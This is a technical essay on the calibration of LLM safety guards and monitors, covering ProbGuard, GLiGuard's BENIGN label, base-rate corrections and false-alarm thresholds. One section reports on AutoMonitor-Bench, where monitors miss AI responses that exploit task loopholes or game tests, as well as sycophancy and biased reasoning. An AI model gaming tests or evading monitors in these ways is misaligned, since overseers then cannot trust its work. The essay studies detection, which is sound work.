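While a model is still writing a response, a guard can also estimate the probability that the finished response will be unsafe. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to do this using observed frequencies. They stopped a model after 5 to 15 tokens, had it finish the response 16 times and used a judge model to label each completion safe or unsafe. If four of the 16 were unsafe, the training target was 0.25. The guard's input is the request and the 50 most probable tokens at each step, with their probabilities.

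After ten tokens, its average ECE over three models and three collections was 3.7%. The best competitor, a version of Qwen3Guard for unfinished text, had 13.1%, but the competitors were at a disadvantage because they weren't trained to predict these frequencies. The training targets seem to matter more than the extra input. A version that saw only the tokens actually written had an ECE of 1.8% on one of the collections with responses from Qwen3, compared with 2.5% for the full version, though it did worse with responses from Llama 3.

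The probabilities are calibrated to the judge model's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. In a test, the judge marked 94.4% of unsafe responses as unsafe, but also 5.8% of safe ones. If only 1% of the possible responses to a request are unsafe, a judge with these error rates would mark about 6.7% of all responses as unsafe. This error would matter much more for ordinary requests than for the harmful ones on which Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard.

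### A third label between "safe" and "unsafe"

Some texts are hard to call safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context. Its strict mode counts them as unsafe and its loose mode as safe. Annotators of the Aegis data could choose "needs caution" when they were uncertain. NVIDIA trained one version of Aegis, Defensive, to treat these cases as unsafe and another, Permissive, to treat them as safe.

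A benchmark with only two labels has to count controversial messages as either safe or unsafe, and this choice can create or remove a calibration error even if the guard's three probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a guard gives each of 100 messages probabilities of 0.5 for "safe", 0.3 for "controversial" and 0.2 for "unsafe", and exactly 50, 30 and 20 of them belong to these classes. The benchmark will label either 20 or 50 of the messages unsafe, depending on where it puts the 30 controversial ones.

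| Treatment of the guard's "controversial" | Probability of "unsafe" | Error if the benchmark counts the 30 as harmful | Error if it counts them as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to "unsafe" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Added to "safe" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Dropped, with the other two rescaled | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

In the last row, renormalising over only "safe" and "unsafe" gives the probability of "unsafe" on the assumption that the message isn't controversial.

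The two versions of Aegis show a similar effect in practice. The table uses Liu and colleagues' ECE figures for prompts, in per cent, and orders the collections by how many of their prompts are harmful.

| Collection | Harmful prompts | Defensive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13 | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31 | 30.2 | 15.7 |
| WildGuardMix | 44 | 8.0 | 12.6 |
| XSTest | 44 | 23.5 | 18.6 |
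| Aegis | 65 | 16.4 | 22.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 9.7 | 16.5 |
| HarmBench | 100 | 50.5 | 59.4 |

The two versions have similar averages, 22.7% and 22.0%, but Permissive is much better calibrated where harmful prompts are rare, and Defensive is better where they are common. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, and its ECE of 26.9% on OpenAI Moderation might be quite different in loose mode.

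### The base-rate correction

The share of harmful texts in these collections, from 13% to 100%, is far higher than most services can expect in their traffic. The base-rate correction for background classes applies here too, and it follows from Bayes' rule. Write $\pi$ for the share of harmful messages where the score $p$ is calibrated. The odds of harm are the odds before seeing the message, multiplied by how much more likely harmful messages are than harmless ones to get this score:

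$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{harmless})} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If only the mix of messages changes, the first factor on the right stays the same. Replacing $\pi$ with the new share $\pi'$ therefore gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. If half of the messages are harmful, the prior odds are 1, so a harmful message is nine times as likely as a harmless one to get this score. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the new odds are 9/999, a probability of about 0.009. This correction subtracts $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$ from the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits. The same correction can be used for LLaDA-Guard's $s$, since Lek and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts.

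| Score where half are harmful | 1 in 10 harmful | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The correction doesn't change how messages rank, so a service can apply it to the threshold instead of the scores. If missing a harmful message is $\lambda$ times as bad as a false alarm, the guard should flag a message when its true probability of harm is above $1/(1+\lambda)$, by the same reasoning as Chow's rule. With $\lambda = 10$ and one harmful message in 1,000, the threshold on the original score is 0.99. The usual threshold of 0.5 would be right only if a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

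A guard with an unsuitable threshold can be worse than no guard. Hu calculates the cost per message as

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss},$$

where FA is the share of harmless messages flagged and Miss the share of harmful ones missed. Flagging nothing costs $\pi\lambda$. With Llama Guard 3's error rates from Safety-Flag and one harmful message in 1,000, using the guard is cheaper than flagging nothing only if a miss costs more than about 73 times as much as a false alarm.

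Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) report in *CorrectGuard* that Qwen3Guard flagged an average of 7% of harmless texts and missed 46% of harmful ones across 13 collections that include jailbreaks and hidden instructions in documents. At these rates, 89% of its alarms would be correct if half of the texts were harmful. If 1,000 of a million messages were harmful, it would raise 540 correct alarms and about 70,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

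Low base rates also require scores near 1 to be calibrated more precisely than ECE can measure. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins, the last covering scores from 0.933 to 1. If a guard gives scores of 0.999 that should be 0.99, the ECE rises by at most 0.009. But after correction for a base rate of one harmful message in 1,000, the probability of harm is 0.09 instead of 0.50. A test set would need several hundred messages with such scores to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, and no prompt collection in that study has more than 754 harmful messages.

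The correction also needs an estimate of $\pi'$. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about ten harmful ones at this rate, but it could easily contain five or fifteen by chance. As with background classes, the correction fails if the messages change, for example when attackers find a new kind of jailbreak. Calibration often does not carry over to new kinds of text. Faulkner and colleagues trained separate models to estimate whether a guard's verdict was right, each time testing them on a collection left out of training. The lowest average ECE was 20.6%.

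### Thresholds that limit the false-alarm rate

A service can choose a threshold without calibrated probabilities if it only needs to limit one kind of error. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor that checks a conversation after every turn and raises an alarm the first time the probability of "safe" falls below a threshold. To keep false alarms at or below a chosen rate $\epsilon$, the simpler of their two methods takes $n$ safe conversations and uses the highest threshold that satisfies

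$$\frac{\text{number of safe conversations flagged} + 1}{n+1} \le \epsilon.$$

With 199 safe calibration conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. The limit holds on average over possible calibration samples. A stricter method usually needs more data, but it guarantees the limit for the sample actually drawn with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Both methods work even with badly calibrated scores because they use only the order of the scores. Both require calibration conversations from the same source as those the monitor will check.

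In tests with Llama Guard on conversations where people tried to provoke harmful responses, the false-alarm rate stayed within the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover the share of harmful conversations the monitor catches, which was below 80% in these tests even at generous limits. A model trained specifically to detect harm in unfinished text caught nearly all the harmful responses in another collection.

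The guarantee doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false either. That share depends on how common harmful conversations are, whereas the guarantee covers only safe conversations and holds at any base rate. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of safe conversations and 80% of harmful ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, only 1.6% of alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%. Certifying that rate with the formula requires at least about 1,250 safe conversations, even if the monitor flags none of them.

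The same method can limit misses instead if it is calibrated on unsafe conversations. Schirmer and colleagues tested this only on wrong answers to mathematics problems, where strict limits on misses led to many false alarms. Data on harmful conversations would be harder to get. A 5% limit on misses requires at least 19 unsafe examples. If one conversation in 1,000 is unsafe, finding that many by random sampling would mean reading about 19,000 conversations.

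## GLiGuard and other monitors that score many harm labels at once

Llama Guard outputs a harm category only after it outputs "unsafe". GLiGuard, which Fastino Labs described in May 2026, scores 14 kinds of harm and a label called BENIGN in the same pass as its safe/unsafe verdict. Each of these 15 labels has its own sigmoid, so BENIGN doesn't take probability away from the harms. But the model processes all the labels together, so adding or removing BENIGN can still change every other score. GLiGuard's decision rule compares the harm scores with the BENIGN score, and without BENIGN the same rule would flag every message.

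### How GLiGuard scores a message

GLiGuard is an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors rather than generating text. It has 300 million parameters, while the guards that Zaratiana and colleagues compared it with have 7 to 27 billion. It processes the label names and the message as one sequence, so each label's vector draws on the whole sequence, and a small network converts that vector to a logit. For a prompt, the labels belong to three tasks: safe/unsafe, the harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies, which have their own BENIGN label. Although the labels are processed together, only the safe/unsafe logits share a softmax, and each harm or jailbreak logit has its own sigmoid.

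Deleting BENIGN could move a harm's score across the usual threshold. A shift of half a nat, which is within the typical range for Jev, would raise a score of 0.40 to 0.52.

### What BENIGN means after training

Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuardTrain, a collection of prompts and responses with safe/unsafe labels. GPT-4.1 assigned each unsafe text to one of the 14 harm categories, and every safe text got the label BENIGN. Each training text therefore had exactly one label on the harm list, although sigmoid outputs allow several. A perfectly trained model's score for "violence" would be the probability of GPT-4.1 choosing that category. A message that is certainly both a threat and a fraud might get 0.5 for each. The ideal scores for the 15 labels would sum to 1, as in a softmax, but the output layer doesn't enforce this.

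During GLiGuard's training, each label had a 15% chance of being absent from the list. When BENIGN was absent for a safe text, the correct score for every remaining label was presumably 0. Because GLiGuard was trained on some lists without BENIGN, deleting that label may shift the scores less than in a model trained only on complete lists.

When an unsafe text's correct harm label was missing from the list, the target for BENIGN presumably stayed at 0. If so, BENIGN means "harmless" rather than "none of the listed labels applies". The two meanings agree on the full list, because one of its 14 categories is "other" harm, but they can differ on a shorter list. For example, a service that doesn't want to act on fraud might delete "non-violent crime", the category that covers it. A fraudulent message might then get 0.10 for BENIGN and 0.15 for "misinformation", and GLiGuard would flag it as misinformation.

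Zaratiana and colleagues also noticed overconfident predictions in early experiments and added an entropy regulariser to the loss. Such a term usually rewards uncertain outputs, which means that the loss is no longer strictly proper. With a weight of $\lambda$, a label with true probability $\eta$ has the ideal output $p$ that satisfies

$$\eta = p + \lambda\, p(1-p) \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The regulariser's weight isn't stated. If it were 0.1, an output of 0.02 would correspond to a true probability of 0.012. The regulariser could still improve calibration if it offsets overconfidence, as focal loss sometimes does. However, it inflates low scores, and most harm scores should be low.

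### How the scores become a verdict

GLiGuard returns every label on the harm list with a score of at least 0.5. If no label reaches 0.5, it returns the one with the highest score. Any returned label other than BENIGN overrides a "safe" verdict from the safe/unsafe classifier, but BENIGN can't override an "unsafe" one. So the harm list flags a message if the highest harm score is at least 0.5 or exceeds the BENIGN score.

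The table shows four cases in which the safe/unsafe classifier answers "safe". The last column assumes that deleting BENIGN leaves the other scores unchanged.

| BENIGN | Top harm | Labels returned | Verdict | Verdict without BENIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.31 | BENIGN | safe | unsafe |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | both | unsafe | unsafe |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | the harm | unsafe | unsafe |
| 0.97 | 0.02 | BENIGN | safe | unsafe |

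In the first case no label reaches 0.5, so GLiGuard returns BENIGN as the top label and gives the verdict "safe". But if BENIGN's score of 0.45 is calibrated, there is a 55% chance that the message is harmful. The verdict doesn't reflect this because the rule considers each harm separately, and the 55% is spread over several.

Without BENIGN, the top label is the harm at 0.31, which overrides the "safe" verdict. The same happens in the last case, even though that message could be harmless. The fallback always returns a harm because every remaining label is one. A developer who deletes BENIGN therefore also has to turn off the fallback, and then both messages are classified as safe again.

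The scores in the second case are incoherent, since the probabilities of BENIGN and a harm can't add up to more than 1. GLiGuard flags the message, and would still flag it if BENIGN scored 0.99 and the harm 0.51. In the third case, the model gives every label a low score, perhaps because the message is unlike its training data, and a difference of 0.01 then decides the verdict.

The final verdict also has no probability of its own. If a message was flagged because of the harm list, its "unsafe" probability from the safe/unsafe softmax may be only 0.2. To report a probability for the verdict, a developer could take the highest of the "unsafe" probability and the harm scores, then fit a curve that maps this number to the observed share of harmful messages.

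### How the override affects accuracy

Zaratiana and colleagues tested the verdict with and without the overrides on five collections of prompts. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. The second-to-last column is the average score on the first three collections, which contain both harmful and harmless prompts. The other two, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts.

| Verdict based on | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average of first three | Average of all |
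|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 82.0 | 87.0 |
| With harm override | 69.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 80.6 | 87.7 |
| With jailbreak override | 70.3 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 80.7 | 87.2 |
| With both | 66.9 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 79.6 | 87.3 |

The harm override was adopted because it had the highest average. But the override can only add flags, and a flag can't be wrong when every prompt is harmful, as in HarmBench. F1 there rose from 95.8% to 99.0%, which implies that the share of missed prompts fell from about 8% to 2%. On the three collections that mix harmful and harmless prompts, average F1 fell by 1.5 points. On four collections of responses, the override raised F1 on HarmBench by 2.1 points and lowered it on the other three, leaving the average at 82.7%.

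GLiGuard's false alarms include labelling a question about whether to ask someone on a date as sexual content, and "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation. Some apparent errors come from the annotations. One collection labels "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe, so a calibrated score for violence would look far too high on that prompt.

Zaratiana and colleagues did not report ECE or any other calibration measure for any label. They also did not test GLiGuard without BENIGN, since their ablation removed only the overrides.

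### Other ways to represent harmless text

The Singapore government uses LionGuard 2 to check text in its own AI services. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network with one output head for each of six kinds of harm and another for safe/unsafe. There is no benign label among the harms. The network doesn't take label names as input, so changing the list of labels requires retraining, which takes less than two minutes.

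The safe/unsafe head and the harm heads disagree on about 4% of examples. Some of these disagreements are coherent, since several harms that each score below 0.5 can together make "unsafe" likely, but a "safe" verdict is never coherent when any harm scores above 0.5. Using the highest harm score as the probability of "unsafe" would remove every disagreement, but that score is the lowest value the coherence bounds allow. Tan and colleagues kept the separate head because it improved F1, and left joint calibration to future work.

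LionGuard 2 keeps its probabilities consistent across levels of severity. For instance, the probability of hate speech can't exceed that of discriminatory statements, the milder level. A similar constraint could keep the probability of "unsafe" at least as high as that of each harm.

Two features of the training data probably affect calibration. Three language models labelled the texts, and Tan and colleagues discarded those on which the models disagreed, so the network had few ambiguous examples from which to learn intermediate probabilities. About 13% of the remaining texts were unsafe. This is closer to the share in real traffic than the shares in the previous section's benchmarks, but most services would still need to correct the scores for their own base rate.

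*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) organises 996 labels in three levels. One of the 16 top-level branches is "safe and benign", with 24 detailed labels for texts that mention danger without being harmful, such as medical information or advice on preventing harm. Another branch covers other and uncertain cases, so the benign labels don't also have to represent the model's doubt.

Opir uses GLiClass, which, like GLiGuard, puts the label names and the text into one encoder. GLiClass then computes one vector for the text and one for each label, and a scoring function turns each text-label pair of vectors into a logit. GLiGuard instead applies its small network to each label's vector alone. In both designs, the labels can influence one another through the encoder.

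Opir's benign labels didn't prevent errors on OR-Bench, which includes many harmless prompts that look harmful. On its largest part, the best Opir model was 50% accurate and GLiGuard was 73% accurate. Stepanov and Smechov suspect that GLiGuard's training data included similar prompts, although Zaratiana and colleagues name only WildGuardTrain as the source of that data. On XSTest, which also tests for false alarms, Opir reached 94% and GLiGuard 83%.

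Stepanov and Smechov call the OR-Bench result a calibration problem but report no ECE. Their training settings suggest that the scores are distorted. The loss gives positive targets a weight of 0.7, which normally means 0.3 for negative ones. If the focal exponent of −1 turns off the rest of the focal loss, the loss is lowest when the predicted odds are 7/3 times the true odds. A harm with a true probability of 0.3 would then score 0.5. Subtracting $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$ from each harm logit would correct this.

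The other distortion affects the safe/unsafe probability. Stepanov and Smechov list only a multi-label loss for training, but they apply a softmax to the "safe" and "unsafe" logits afterwards. If each logit learned to answer its own yes/no question, then for a text with probability $\eta$ of being unsafe, the ideal difference between them is

$$s_{\text{unsafe}} - s_{\text{safe}} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} - \log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta} = 2\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

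The softmax therefore squares the odds, so a true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.94. A temperature of 2 would correct this. Both corrections assume ideal training, so a developer should check them on labelled data.

*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) treats safe/unsafe and the harm categories as separate tasks. It doesn't list the harm categories, so it is unclear whether they include a benign one. The researchers trained one version that reads the labels and the text together and another that encodes them separately, so that a service can store the label vectors and reuse them. The joint version averaged 73.8% F1 on five safety tests and the separate version averaged 74.3%, so reading the labels with the text gave no advantage on those tests.

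Minko and colleagues left calibration to future work, but one of their experiments suggests that GLiNER Guard is overconfident. They passed uncertain cases to YuFeng-XGuard, a much larger guard. With a confidence threshold of 0.99, GLiNER Guard decided 38% of the prompts in a multilingual collection by itself, and the combined F1 was 81.1%, compared with 85.8% for YuFeng-XGuard alone. If GLiNER Guard's confidence were calibrated, at most 1% of those verdicts would be wrong, or 0.38% of all the prompts. So few errors could explain the lower F1 only if fewer than about 6% of the prompts were harmful. If 40% were harmful, at least 7% of the verdicts GLiNER Guard gave by itself must have been wrong.

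### Asking a monitor for more than a verdict

GLiGuard's override suggests that judging categories as well as safety can raise false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses, one with misbehaviour and one without. The misbehaviour includes insecure code, answers swayed by a hint in the prompt, and attempts to satisfy a test without doing the task. One prompt asked only whether the response contained misbehaviour. The other also told the monitor to quote evidence of any misbehaviour. Neither main prompt asked for a category, so the benchmark doesn't show whether naming one raises false alarms.

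Asking monitors for evidence made them miss fewer violations of safety rules and permissions but raise many more false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that monitors over-interpret passages that are easy to quote. For sycophancy and biased reasoning, false alarms stayed low and misses stayed high with either prompt. Asking a monitor to name a category might also lead it to find something that fits, especially if the list has no benign option, but this needs to be tested separately.

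Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to detect insecure code and similar violations. Training cut its miss rate on these from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But the trained model missed 86% of the coding responses that exploited loopholes in the task. This kind of misbehaviour was missing from the training data, so the model classed most of it as benign.

### A test with and without BENIGN

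A developer can measure what BENIGN does by giving GLiGuard the same messages with three different lists:

1. the 14 harms and BENIGN
2. the 14 harms only
3. the 14 harms and an irrelevant label such as "cooking"

The third list separates the effect of BENIGN from the effect of adding any label. All other tasks in the input should stay the same, since their labels can also influence the scores. The separate version of GLiNER Guard would be a useful control because, if it encodes each label by itself, its harm logits should be identical with all three lists.

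The first two measurements need no annotations. The first is how far each harm's logit moves between lists. If deleting BENIGN raises the logit for "violence" by about 0.3 on every message, subtracting 0.3 corrects it, but no single correction will work if the shift varies from −0.5 to 1.1 across messages. The second is how often, and by how much, the scores break the coherence bounds. If BENIGN and a harm both score 0.60, their sum is 1.20, which exceeds the limit of 1 by 0.20. A BENIGN score of 0.30 is also incoherent when the harm scores add up to 0.40, because those harm scores imply at least a 60% chance that the message is harmless.

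Measuring the ECE of each label requires people to annotate messages, and they should mark every harm that applies instead of choosing one. Most harms are too rare for a simple random sample, so the developer could annotate every message with a harm score above 0.3 under any of the lists and one in 100 of the rest, counting each message sampled from the rest as 100. Comparing each label's average score with its frequency is also useful. If a harm occurs in 0.1% of messages and its average score is 2%, the ECE may be only 0.019, but the scores are on average twenty times too high. A developer who adds a new harm to the list should measure it the same way. In *SCX Router*, Stepanov, Smechov and colleagues (2026) warn that a new label's score is "not automatically calibrated", although their GLiClass model can produce it immediately.

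Finally, the developer should compare verdicts at a realistic base rate, with the fallback and the override each turned on and off. For example, the override might lower the share of harmful messages missed from 8% to 2%, as on HarmBench, but raise the share of harmless messages flagged from 3% to 5%.

| | Without override | With override |
|---|---|---|
| F1 if half of the messages are harmful | 94% | 97% |
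| Harmful messages caught per million, if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | 920 | 980 |
| False alarms per million | 29,970 | 49,950 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 3.0% | 1.9% |

In the more realistic traffic, the override adds 333 false alarms for each additional harmful message it catches, though it looks like an improvement on a balanced benchmark.
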